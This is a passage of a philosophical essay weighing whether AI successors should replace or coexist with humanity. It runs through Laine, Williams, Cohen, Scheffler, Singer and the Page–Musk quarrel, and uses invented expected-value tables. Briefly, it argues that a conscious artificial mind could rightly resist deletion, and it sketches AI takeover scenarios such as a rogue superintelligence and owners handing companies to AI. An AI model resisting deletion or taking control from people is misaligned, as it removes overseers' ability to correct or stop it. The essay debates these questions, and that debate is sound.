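In The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that the further a civilisation departs from present-day humans, the less we can judge whether things are going well in it. He asks what murder would mean to a digital mind that can copy itself without limit. He concludes that we should give the future moral weight only if it is recognisably human. That conclusion is too strong, because a being could suffer terribly even if we understood nothing else about it. But his doubt about our ability to judge is a problem for anyone who says that such a civilisation would be better. Moravec had an answer to the question about copies, but it relied on a theory of what makes someone the same person, and other theories give other answers.

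If the successors would be more moral, they would also be less likely to push humans aside. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and they are conscious individuals with hopes of their own. He would still want humanity to fight back, because he puts rights to life, liberty and property before the question of which species is more advanced. He adds that aliens who want to kill humanity are not as superior as they think. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force.

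So a morally excellent successor could take over only with people's agreement. Even if people agreed, it might decline out of concern for what would happen to them afterward.

### The man who wanted a more forest-like forest

Rudolf Laine thinks successionists reason wrongly about value, and illustrates this with a parable. You are walking in a forest when a man tells you he could make a much "forestier" one out of plastic plants and drones. You say you like real plants. He asks what you like about them, and you mention that they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have insects living in them. He offers to build plastic plants with more of each quality, and accuses you of depriving future generations of infinitely better plants.

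Laine thinks the man is wrong to assume that the list captures everything that matters about a forest. He doubts that anyone could define love or happiness well enough to let a machine maximize every property in the definition and discard everything else. He argues that it wouldn't help if people kept choosing the result, because people addicted to fentanyl keep choosing fentanyl.

He also argues against treating a scientific quantity, such as complexity, as what gives the universe its value. One standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A short program can print a million zeros, but printing a list of a million random coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the list. Random noise therefore scores higher than any novel of the same length, and a universe that maximised this kind of complexity would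 be noise. Maximising entropy would turn matter into a thin, uniform gas, and maximising its opposite, negentropy, would leave everything frozen and motionless. He thinks "intelligence" seems to escape the problem only because nobody can define it exactly enough to see what its maximum would look like.

Some measures avoid his examples. Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett proposed in the 1980s, is roughly how long the shortest program that produces an object takes to run. A row of zeros and random noise both score low, while something with a long history of development can score high. But a tedious calculation that runs for a trillion years also scores high, so logical depth isn't what we care about either. Laine's test works well against theories based on maximising a single quantity, but it doesn't affect a successionist who values many goods and wants a sensible amount of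 each.

His readers made a better case for the improver than the man in the parable does. One pointed out that a plastic forest would obviously be worse, and described one that might be better. Its trees would be as tall as redwoods, with soil and streams of life high in their branches, handholds for climbing and walkways between them. Some would bear peaches and others walnuts. The forest would have fireflies, glowing mushrooms and wolves that never attacked people, but no mosquitoes. The same reader noted that logging and disease have already changed American forests enormously. Less than 1% of the original forest in the East remains, and a fungus has all but destroyed the American chestnut. People who regret these changes can hardly insist that no large change to a forest could be good.

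This answers Laine well, because it shows that an improvement can keep what people value and add to it. But the comparison is limited, because the new forest is better for the people who walk in it and replaces only trees, which have no opinion about being replaced. Artificial minds would replace the people themselves. The reader also wouldn't want every forest on Earth replaced with this one, because variety is valuable, and that is an argument for artificial minds coexisting with human ones.

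In the reader's other example, someone in fifty years' time might know an AI so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that they preferred to leave it as their descendant instead of having children. If everybody felt that way, humans would gradually disappear, much as Shiller proposes. The objection that successionists worship a formula doesn't apply to this person, who isn't trying to maximise anything. But the case for the AI still depends on whether it is conscious.

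### What if the successors feel nothing?

A machine that sounds compassionate but has no experiences isn't compassionate in the ordinary sense, and nothing can go well or badly for it from its own point of view. Alexander thinks erasing consciousness from the universe might be a total loss. He writes that if we are lucky, consciousness comes with all information processing, so anything clever enough to outcompete us would be at least as conscious as we are. If we are unlucky, only a few of the many ways to process information produce consciousness, and a very capable machine may use one of the others.

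Shiller is optimistic that artificial minds could have experiences. Engineers can increasingly reproduce what neurons do, and if they could reproduce it completely, they could build creatures that behave as we do, as a result of similar processes. We already attribute experiences to other animals on this sort of evidence. Shiller admits that the evidence isn't conclusive, and it is weaker for today's systems, which produce human-like writing by a process quite unlike ours.

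Experts had not settled by 2026 whether a computer could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious when it makes information available to many specialised processes at once, which a computer could do. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, so an ordinary digital computer would have almost none even if it simulated a brain perfectly. Others think that only living things can feel, because feeling grew out of the processes that keep a body alive. Aguirre complained in 2025 that there was no reliable theory of consciousness, and that is still true. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that it didn't know whether Claude has moral status.

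The disagreement over machine consciousness matters more for replacement than for any other decision about AI. Treating an unconscious machine kindly costs a company a little money, but if humanity died out in favour of unconscious machines, it would have given up its existence for successors that experience nothing.

Alexander would want more than consciousness in our successors. He would rather give way to a population of distinct individuals than to something like a hive mind, and he isn't sure whether many copies of one AI would be more like the first or the second. The difference affects any attempt to add up value, because a million identical copies in identical states might count as a million lives or as one.

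He also hopes that successors would care about art, science and philosophy. Any powerful being will study physics, since it is useful for almost every goal, even making paperclips. But he suspects that music is a by-product of how human brains happen to work, so a mind built ruthlessly for one purpose might have none. One of his readers objected that this is snobbery, like thinking less of people who enjoy genre novels. The reader argued that if the successors are full of joy, it shouldn't matter where the joy comes from.

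A being doesn't need to like music to have moral status, because its suffering matters either way. But a successor to humanity has to meet a higher standard. For example, a contented cow has interests that count, but hardly anyone would choose cows to succeed us.

### How much would coexistence cost?

Suppose humans create 1 unit of value from each unit of resources, while machines create 100 if they are conscious and none if they aren't, with an even chance of each. These numbers are invented, but they favor the machines.

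| Who gets the resources | Value if machines are conscious | Value if they are not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Machines only | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Machines 99.9%, humans 0.1% | 99.901 | 0.001 | 49.951 |

Full replacement has an expected value of 50, compared with 1 for a purely human world. Leaving humans a thousandth of the resources lowers the expected value from 50 to 49.951, or about 0.1%. More generally, if machines have probability p of creating V times as much value as humans would with the same resources, reserving a fraction h of the resources for humans lowers the expected value by a fraction h × (1 − 1/(pV)), which is always less than h.

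So the case for replacing humans, rather than living alongside them, rests on a gain of about 0.1% and on the premise that we must create as much value as possible. Someone who thinks it is enough for the future to go extremely well has no reason to give up the last thousandth. Shiller's own principle doesn't support giving it up either, because he asks for sacrifices that bring great improvements for comparatively little loss, and this one would bring a tiny improvement for the loss of all the remaining humans. His premises support a world of mostly machines, and he comes close to admitting this when he writes of a "token number" of humans.

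That may not comfort many people, since a thousandth could be very little. If machines stayed on Earth, 0.1% of the land would be about the size of Bangladesh, where roughly 170 million people live. The human population would have to fall by about 98% to live there at the same density. Leaving humans half of the Earth would lower the expected value to 25.5, a serious loss for anyone who accepts the numbers. The arithmetic is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid human extinction than to leave room for most people's descendants.

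But less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so machines that could collect the rest in space would lose almost nothing by leaving the whole planet to humans. Bentham's Bulldog suggested a similar bargain. The machines might not keep it, but nobody who wanted the best outcome would have a strong reason to break it.

The table also assumes that nobody can correct a mistake. If the surviving humans discovered that the machines felt nothing and took all the resources back, coexistence would be worth about 50.45, more than full replacement. Leaving aside any value lost in the meantime, a one-in-ten chance of getting the resources back would be just enough to make coexistence the better option. If Aguirre is right about the fern, the chance may be lower, so it would be much safer to find out whether machines are conscious before giving them nearly everything.

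### Successors as insurance

Artificial successors look most attractive if humanity has already died out. The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed in 2024 that people should prepare them as a fallback in case runaway climate change, a pandemic or some other catastrophe destroys humanity. As Alexandre Erler explains in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), they regard extinction as a tragedy and don't recommend replacement as an ideal. The successors wouldn't need to be better than humans, since without them nobody would be left.

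Erler worries first that the money and effort might do more good if spent on preventing extinction. He also doubts that the insurance would cover a catastrophe caused by AI. A rogue superintelligence would probably want computing power for its own purposes, so it would have a reason to stop the successors from using any. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors might be ready in time to resist it. But a friendly network strong enough to defeat it could presumably save the humans too.

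Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue machine might turn out to be an acceptable successor. Erler sees little reason to expect it to have the qualities they hope for. In the usual scenarios, such a machine is an unconscious tool that pursues a goal in a perverse way, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure quickly.

He accepts that it would be irresponsible to plan only for success, and people with smoke alarms still insure their houses. But house insurance pays someone who survived the fire. Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that people might survive as their successors, even if those successors have no experiences. On one theory of personal identity, you continue to exist as long as a strong enough chain of connections links your memories, beliefs and desires to later ones. If an unconscious system can have memories and beliefs, you could live on as what Erler calls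 an "AI zombie".

Erler thinks the idea is coherent but not persuasive. He expects that few people would want extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking, unaware of anything, even if they became brilliant pianists or finished a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also sees little value in a world where machines like AlphaZero kept improving at everything and no one noticed. He concludes that the proposal makes most sense as a case for developing conscious AI. Humanity's disappearance would be what he calls a "benign" extinction if individual people could survive as conscious AI.

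Unconscious machines could still be useful as insurance if they brought humans back. Moravec's 1978 vision of a machine civilisation included this possibility. A system built for that purpose would need to be reliable and have a good archive, but it wouldn't have to be worth more than people or feel anything.

Creating artificial successors as insurance against a catastrophe could also benefit people alive today. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that making such beings could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue in the universe after we die. He calls this a "collective afterlife". It might comfort people who fear that everything they worked for will come to nothing. But people who feel insured sometimes take more risks, and a government that believed it had worthy successors might try less hard to prevent a catastrophe.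 Weizenbaum had a similar fear about Moravec's book.

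## What justifies loyalty to humanity?

Most of the arguments against replacement so far have been cautious. The machines might feel nothing, and leaving humans a share of the world would take few resources. Someone who relied only on these arguments would have to reconsider if the machines proved to be conscious and resources ran short. Many humanists want a firmer position, that humans may, or should, favour humanity's continuation and self-rule even over beings who really are superior. Philosophers have offered several quite different grounds for this view, called species-loyal humanism.

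### Williams and the aliens

The best-known defence is *The Human Prejudice*, an essay by the English philosopher Bernard Williams that appeared in 2006, three years after his death. Williams argues that the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. He thinks Renaissance writers, who rated humanity's importance very highly, and Bertrand Russell, who seemed to think it tiny given the vastness of space, both wrongly assumed that human beings have some definite importance in the scheme of things. Human lives matter from our own point of view, and the lack of a cosmic one doesn't make them insignificant.

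If Williams is right, people cannot take the point of view of the universe, as Sutton invites them to do. The argument is weaker against Shiller, who starts from the ordinary human belief that we should care how well off future generations are.

When people hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they send help without asking anything else about them. Critics call this speciesism, or giving a being's interests more weight merely because of its species, and they want a better reason, such as rationality or self-awareness. Williams asks why those properties should count if being human doesn't. If they count because we value them, then being human should count as well, since we also value human beings. If they count because they are simply better, the argument returns to the idea that the universe favors us.

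Williams also doubts that people could be impartial if they tried. Some philosophers correct for human bias by imagining an ideal observer who takes in everybody's suffering equally. Williams thinks that feeling the pain of every creature on Earth, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. The obvious objection is that the observer would also feel the world's happiness. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by recalling Alyosha Karamazov, who refuses to create a happy world if that requires torturing one child to death. Joy might be little consolation to someone who felt the suffering. But this shows only that a human mind could not bear impartiality. An artificial mind might manage it, and successionists could count that as another way in which it was better than ours.

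Williams ends his essay by imagining that aliens arrive on Earth who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much cultural independence leads to trouble, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Humans divide into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters organise under a banner such as "Defend humanity". In a harder version, the aliens study our history fairly and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until somebody removes us. A person who judges everything by principles that any rational being could share might have to agree with them. Williams thinks the only question left is then "Which side are you on?"

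The main objection to the essay is that a white supremacist could ask the same question. Williams points out that racists, when pressed to justify themselves, had to invent claims about the intelligence or character of other races, whereas people who rescue humans from fires don't rely on any further claim. This isn't a strong defence. As Julian Savulescu objects, a racist could drop those claims and just say "he's one of us", and Williams himself accepts that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

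Another of Williams's replies works for animals but not for artificial minds. Animals can't ask us to justify ourselves, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks of black people this way is already prejudiced, because they can speak for themselves. But a superintelligence could speak for itself too. Williams anticipated this, and wrote that anyone who thought the only question about his aliens was how humans should treat them would have "seriously underestimated the problem".

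His most useful reply is that loyalty to a group isn't always racist. He compares the resisters to a people such as the Basques who defend their culture against a larger one. He observes that critical people tend to oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but accept it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that a dominant group's loyalty usually serves to keep other people down, while a subordinate group's loyalty helps the group survive. White supremacy, for example, was evil because of what it did to everybody else. If so, humans may refuse to let anyone manage or remove them, but their loyalty doesn't entitle them to mistreat artificial minds. It also follows that loyalty to humanity would be easiest to defend after a superintelligence had taken over and made humans the subordinate group, although they would then have the least power to act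 on it.

On Williams's behalf, Grau claims only that being human can matter morally. He leaves open how much it matters, and allows that some non-human could have a status equal to ours or higher. He adds that the relevant idea of a human is the everyday one, not the biologist's, so the objection that a genetic code seems an arbitrary thing to care about doesn't apply. This is a good answer, but the everyday idea of a human can broaden. A robot that had grown up in a family and shared its jokes might come to count as one of us, and people loyal to humanity would then disagree about whom that included.

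### Favouring one's own

Partiality means giving extra weight to people with whom one has a special relationship, such as family. In an earlier essay Williams described a man who can save only one of two people in danger, his wife or a stranger. Williams wrote that the man has "one thought too many" if he stops to work out whether morality permits him to prefer his wife. He can prefer her without believing that she is a better person than the stranger. In the same way, humans might favour one another without claiming to be better than machines.

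Marriage, however, is a much closer relation than shared species membership, and nearly all humans are strangers to one another. According to Grau, even the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who disagrees with Williams, grants that special relations may justify a little partiality towards humans. Such relations give a much stronger reason to favour living people and their children than to favour humanity in the distant future. One reader of Rudolf Laine's essay against successionism wrote that he felt no more attached to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of machines, so partiality gives him little reason to favour humans other than the people he knows.

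Partiality also has limits. It allows people to do more for their own side, but not to do whatever they like to everyone else. A father may pay for his daughter's piano lessons with money that could have saved a stranger's life, but if she needs a kidney, he may not take one from the child next door. If conscious artificial minds already existed, humans couldn't use partiality to justify enslaving them. This limit doesn't count against declining to create such minds, because nothing can be taken from a being that never exists.

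Defenders of the mind-children reply can also appeal to partiality, since parents often put their children before themselves. But partiality depends on existing relationships, and nobody has a relationship with a machine that hasn't been built. Such relationships may develop, and someone who has talked to the same AI every day for twenty years might reasonably care about it more than about most humans. Even then, she could sacrifice only her own interests, just as a mother willing to die for her son doesn't think she may sacrifice her neighbours for him.

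Partiality can even be a reason to build a superintelligence. If one were safe and could cure a little girl's leukaemia, her parents' partiality towards her would give them a powerful reason to want it soon.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argues for "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it.

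Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, explain the idea with an invented story about Michelangelo's *David*. The statue has used up a unique material, so Michelangelo would have to destroy it to carve an Eve that everyone agrees would be even more beautiful. On Cohen's view, he should still leave *David* alone, because exchanging it for Eve would treat it as valuable only for the beauty it contains, so that anything more beautiful could replace it. People can also value a thing because of its place in their own lives. A family with an arthritic old dog doesn't want to exchange her for a livelier puppy, although the puppy would make a better pet.

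Cohen applied this to human nature. Asked whether he would use genetics to remove envy, he said he wouldn't want to eliminate all our bad features, partly because they help make humans "the particular valuable creatures that we personally cherish". Shiller would leave such faults out. Cohen also imagined a man replacing his own defective body parts, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones. He called this "surely a ghastly scenario", though Moravec had described almost the same operation as a way of staying alive.

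The usual objection is that humanity changes anyway. Everyone who was alive in 1900 has died, and few people today would want to live by the customs of 1700. If conservatives can accept these changes, it is unclear why they should object to machines succeeding humans. They can answer that a choir survives the loss of all its singers if new ones join a few at a time and learn the music from the old, which is different from shutting the choir down and hiring a better one. Panickssery's chimpanzees, who gradually evolve into something greater, resemble the choir that replaces its singers gradually.

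The answer works against sudden replacement, but artificial minds could also join a few at a time. Pugh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about human enhancement. They think Cohen's view limits how people may change themselves but doesn't forbid change, and may even support enhancements that preserve what is valuable about humans.

Others think Cohen noticed something real but explained it wrongly. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge actions purely by their results can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as a value. *David* would then be worth more than Eve after all. The statues give this some support, since far fewer people would mind if Michelangelo had finished Eve yesterday and wanted to destroy her for something better. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*,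 relies on the fact that people become attached to the things in their lives and are hurt by losing them. This explains the old dog well, but it helps less against Shiller's gentle extinction, because once the last humans had died nobody would be left to feel the loss.

Cohen didn't think the bias was absolute. If the replacement is good enough, it may be right to accept it, although people should still mourn what they gave up. This matters because successionists promise enormous gains. Take the invented numbers from the earlier comparison of replacement and coexistence, and add an amount L for the fact that humanity, an existing thing of value, continues:

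- Full replacement is worth 50.
- Coexistence, with 0.1% of the resources for humans, is worth 49.951 + L.
- A purely human world is worth 1 + L.

Coexistence becomes better than full replacement once L exceeds 0.049, a very small bias. But no value of L, however large, makes the purely human world better than coexistence. This gives a conservative like Cohen a good reason to oppose humanity's disappearance, but not yet a reason to oppose artificial minds that leave humanity in existence. To oppose those minds, the conservative would also have to count human self-rule as an existing thing worth keeping.

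### Why it matters that humanity goes on

Cohen's argument would apply to a statue as well as to a species, but the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason for loyalty specific to humanity. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks how you would react to learning that you will live a normal life but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He expects that most people would be horrified and lose interest in much of what they do.

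Part of the horror would be grief for loved ones who died in the collision. To exclude that grief, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people become infertile. Nobody dies early, but there will be no more humans once the present ones have died. He thinks many activities would still seem less worthwhile. A scientist searching for a cancer cure that was decades away would be working for nobody. Scheffler concludes that people depend, more than they realise, on the existence of strangers who haven't been born. People know that everyone now alive will be dead in about 120 years, but they carry on cheerfully enough because others will take their place.

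Successionists can ask why those who come after us have to be human. John Danaher, for example, has suggested that artificial offspring could provide a "collective afterlife", a phrase Scheffler also uses. Whether successors need to be human depends on what a person is trying to do. A mathematician might be content for machines to extend her theorems, though perhaps less so if they understood the theorems without experiencing anything. A cancer researcher wouldn't be content with machine successors, because his cure is useless to beings without cells. Nor would a woman who has taught her grandchildren Yiddish songs so that somebody will go on singing them, since an archive of the songs wouldn't be enough for her.

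Scheffler's reason is also weaker if humanity's replacement is far off. He discusses the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding. The boy is funny because an end billions of years away doesn't make homework pointless. Humanity's replacement in a million years might not make cancer research pointless either, so the argument applies mainly to a succession that comes soon.

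A critic could also complain that Scheffler explains why humanity's survival matters to *us*, which makes future people sound like a means of keeping up our morale. Johann Frick's "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) argues that it matters in itself. Frick thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to keep it going is the right response to that value. He prefers this to the explanation that humanity should survive because more happy people will then get to live. That explanation gives a poor reason for loyalty to humans, since machines might produce happy lives more efficiently. People also value languages and animal species for their own sake. Someone who values the Welsh language wants people to go on speaking it, but not because the world would otherwise have fewer conversations.

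But humanity presumably has this value because of what humans can do, such as reason, make art and understand right and wrong. If artificial minds could do the same, their civilisation would also be valuable for its own sake, perhaps more so. Frick's view therefore has to be combined with Cohen's to justify loyalty to humanity. A man may love his friend for her wit without being willing to exchange her for someone wittier, and people may likewise value humanity for its art without wanting to replace it with a civilisation that makes better art.

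Frick's reason would be satisfied if humans survived under a superintelligence that made every decision, but Scheffler's might not be. If the superintelligence were going to cure cancer next week, the researcher would have as little reason to go to the laboratory as if the asteroid were coming.

### A right that needs no proof

Laine's 2026 essay is more combative. He thinks people don't have to win an argument about value to go on existing, or apologise because their atoms could be put to other uses. They may protect themselves and their part of the universe, and pursue goals simply because they have them, even if somebody claims to have proved that another arrangement would be better. He calls this "territoriality". Williams makes a similar point by quoting the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner on being attacked by a tiger: "I defend against him not my right, but myself."

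One of Laine's readers objected that anyone could say the same. The founders of AI companies could ignore his arguments and keep building because that is their goal. An artificial mind could claim the whole reachable universe. If nobody has to justify anything, the strongest will get what they want, and machines may soon be the strongest.

The objection fails because the right to defend oneself doesn't include a right to take whatever one wants. A householder may lock his door without showing that he makes better use of the house than a burglar would, but this doesn't entitle him to the house next door. An artificial mind whose interests count could have the same right, so it could resist deletion but not seize the Earth. Humans and machines could both have this right without contradiction. Williams considered a similar arrangement for aliens too different to share a life with us, in which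 both sides would agree not to attack each other and to live at a distance. The right would not protect the founders if what they were building would take over everybody else's territory, and it doesn't settle who should get the empty galaxies.

The same reader pointed out that humans might lose their influence without anyone violating their property rights. In Ball's story, owners hand their companies to AI systems one at a time. A right of self-defence doesn't help here, because there is no attacker. People would need a right to govern themselves, which would let them pass laws against changes that nobody had forced on them.

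The right to self-government is familiar from the end of empires. Before Ghana became independent in 1957, Kwame Nkrumah's newspaper carried the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity." Ghanaians didn't have to show that they would run the country better than the British, and it would have been insulting to ask. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence's skill at government wouldn't entitle it to govern people who hadn't agreed to it. But Ghanaians' right to rule Ghana gave them no right to rule Britain, so humans who appealed to the same right couldn't also insist on ruling conscious machines forever.

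### Which grounds support "never build it"?

The grounds differ in what they protect, and this determines how far each of them goes.

| Ground | What it protects | Does it oppose replacing humanity? | Does it oppose building a superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to one's side (Williams) | Humanity's existence and its say over its own life | Yes | Yes, if building it means losing that say |
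| Partiality | Living people and those close to them | Yes, mainly in the near future | Only while it endangers them |
| Conserving what exists (Cohen) | Humanity as an existing thing of value | Yes, unless the gain is great enough | No, unless self-rule is also worth conserving |
| The importance of survival (Scheffler, Frick) | Humanity's continuation | Yes | No, if human life and its projects go on |
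| Self-defence and self-rule (Laine) | People's control over their own lives | Yes, unless they agree to it | Yes, until they agree to it |

Partiality, conservation and the importance of survival are reasons not to let a superintelligence replace us, but they give little reason to reject one that looks after people well. Loyalty and self-rule are reasons to reject even a benevolent manager, because it would violate both. But they rule out building a superintelligence only if Aguirre is right that humans couldn't control a mind so far beyond their own.

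A right to self-rule still doesn't justify never giving up control, since people can agree to give it up, at least on their own behalf. Loyalty is different because it doesn't have to give way when others agree. A resister in Williams's story wouldn't have to join the aliens even if most of her neighbours had done so after careful thought. Similarly, the Scots who weren't confused in their loyalty to Scotland included some who went on opposing the union with England long after the Scottish parliament voted for it in 1707.

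So the view that we should never build a superintelligence needs something like Williams's defense of loyalty to humanity, and even that gives it limited support. Williams showed that this loyalty makes sense and doesn't rest on a mistake about the universe, but not that everyone must feel it or that it must outweigh everything a superintelligence could offer. A person can commit to never building one and try to persuade others to do the same, but she can't accuse those who decline of an error in reasoning.

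### How much change can a humanist accept?

People who are loyal to humanity also have to decide what would count as losing it. Pope Leo XIV gives a traditional answer in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. In a passage quoted in Sigal Samuel's Vox essay, he writes that when new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity, "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Samuel takes this as an example of a humanism that would use technology to cure diseases but not to augment the species. The quoted sentence doesn't quite rule out augmentation, since a woman with an implant that improved her memory might remain profoundly human.

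Catholics also have a ground for loyalty that Williams thought was dying out. They believe God made humans in his image and became human himself, so humans matter absolutely, not only to each other. This ground is stronger than any of the philosophers' five because, on this view, no machine could outrank humans by being cleverer. But people who don't believe in God can't use it.

Samuel wants a humanism that allows for more change. She argues that "human" has never been a fixed category, because farming changed our diet and thereby our jaws, and algorithms are now changing our attention. She agrees with the successionists that people won't look the same in a thousand or a million years, but disagrees with them about who decides what is valuable. She holds that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". Like Williams, she denies that value comes from a cosmic vantage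 point.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Samuel interviewed, calls humanism based on fixed human traits "the naive version of humanism". In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor borrows from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset the idea that humans have the task of making themselves. She fears that AI systems trained on records of the past will reflect it back at us and make it harder to become anything new. On this view, humans may change a great deal as long as they choose the changes themselves. Letting a machine choose would be a loss even if it chose well, so Vallor's humanism protects people's ability to keep shaping themselves more than any particular kind of body or brain.

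A humanist who gives up fixed traits, however, needs another way to tell a change in humanity from its end. Panickssery's conditions, that change be gradual and that the people it affects agree to it, would help. They would rule out the plan of the biologist at the New York symposium, who wanted AI to direct human evolution and expected only a select group to come through. They wouldn't rule out a slow, voluntary merger with machines, even if the eventual result looked nothing like us. A humanist who finds that result intolerable will have to go back to naming some traits that people must keep.

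Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft is more concerned with limiting the machines. In November 2025 he announced that the company would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people. He wants such systems to stay within limits and have little autonomy, and his main examples are systems that solve particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. A machine that far surpassed every doctor but could do little else wouldn't be a superintelligence in the usual sense, and humans might well be able to control it. If it surpassed people at nearly everything, Suleyman would face the same problem of control that Aguirre illustrates with his fern.

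He has also argued that companies should build AI for people rather than AI that seems to be a person. The mind-children reply would then not apply, because there would be nobody to call our children, and human interests would not conflict with those of machines. This proposal depends on engineers being able to tell which designs produce a mind with interests of its own, and so far no one can.

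## Who is being speciesist?

People who side with humanity over machines have to answer the charge of speciesism. Elon Musk is the best-known person to face it. His friend Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a speciesist during an argument about AI.

### The quarrel between Page and Musk

The physicist Max Tegmark witnessed at least one such argument, which he describes in *Life 3.0* (2017). At a party that Musk and his then wife gave in the Napa Valley on 18 July 2015, Page and Musk argued into the early hours while a crowd gathered. Page held that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos, and that life could spread through the galaxy only in digital form. He thought things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital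 life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called him "specieist", which Tegmark explains as treating some forms of life as inferior just because they are made of silicon and not carbon.

Musk's own version is harsher. On 28 April 2026, he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all the humans. According to the testimony quoted in The Ringer (2026), Page answered "that will be fine as long as AI survives" and called Musk a speciesist "for being pro-human". Musk had told the story in interviews, but this was the first time he had told it under oath, according to TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*. Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman* reports that a complaint he filed in February 2024 also includes the insult, spelled "specist".

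Accounts differ on when and where the quarrel happened. A Business Insider article quoted by the SSC Podcast (2024) places it at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015. Musk turned 44 that June, which roughly fits Tegmark's date. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk dates it to 2013, and The Ringer's report of the testimony places it at Page's home. Musk and Page were close friends who often talked about AI, so the accounts may describe several arguments.

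Musk told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). But a quarrel in July 2015 can't have been the whole reason, because Sam Altman had already proposed such a laboratory to Musk in an email of 25 May 2015. Musk also testified that Page never spoke to him again after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*.

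Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The court therefore never had to decide whether the story was true. Page doesn't seem to have given his own version in public. Musk runs his own AI company, so he had an obvious interest in making his rivals look dangerous. Tegmark wasn't neutral either, because Musk had pledged money for his institute's research programme, but Tegmark published his account years before anyone went to court. His account confirms the insult but not the remark that human extinction would be fine, and it describes Page as expecting a good outcome.

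### What speciesism forbids

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer objects to favouring one's own species because he thinks the same interest should count equally, whoever has it. A slap that makes a baby cry may hardly bother a horse, so slapping the baby is worse. But hitting the horse hard enough to cause it the same amount of pain would be just as bad. Giving interests equal weight doesn't require treating humans and animals the same way, since a pig, for example, has no interest in voting.

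Singer's principle extends easily from species to materials, so it gives conscious machines moral status. If a machine could feel pain, its pain would matter as much as the same amount of pain in a person. Someone who ignored that pain because the machine was made of silicon would be making the mistake Page describes in Tegmark's account.

If the conversation went as Musk testified, however, Page misused the word "speciesist", because Musk was objecting to the death of every human being. Nearly everyone has a strong interest in not being killed, and taking that interest into account isn't a bias. Likewise, someone who thinks whalers shouldn't exterminate the blue whale isn't prejudiced in favour of whales.

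Over dinner at the same party, Page told Tegmark that the question of whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. On Singer's view, that question has to come first, because a being that can't feel anything has no interests to weigh. If the machines felt nothing, preferring humans to them would not be speciesist.

Even if the machines were conscious, the principle wouldn't require anyone to replace humans with them. If a woman and a machine have an equally strong wish to go on living, equal weight means that neither may ignore the other's wish, but it doesn't mean that the woman should die. That conclusion again depends on the premise that people must create as much value as possible. Singer, a utilitarian, accepts something like that premise, but other opponents of speciesism reject it. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), the philosopher Tom Regan argued that animals have rights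 which nobody may override merely to increase total value. A follower of Regan could campaign for the rights of conscious machines and still think it deeply wrong to replace even one human with a machine.

### Is it a prejudice to favour humans?

Singer replied to Bernard Williams in *Peter Singer Under Fire* (2009), a collection of essays by his critics with his answers. Williams had imagined people asking one another "Which side are you on?" when superior aliens decide to remove humanity. Singer pointed out that people ask this in wars and ethnic conflicts to make any doubt look like treason. He thought people should answer that they are on the side that does what is right. He considered it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would find that only humanity's removal could prevent much greater injustice and misery. But if that were the case, he thought people should overcome their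 instinct to stand by their own species.

He is right that the question isn't an argument. His answer also concedes less to successionists than it seems to, because the aliens want to remove humanity to prevent terrible harm. A successionist who wants to replace harmless humans with happier machines would need a judge who thought that adding happiness could also justify removing them. And "the side that does what is right" might well be the side defending itself.

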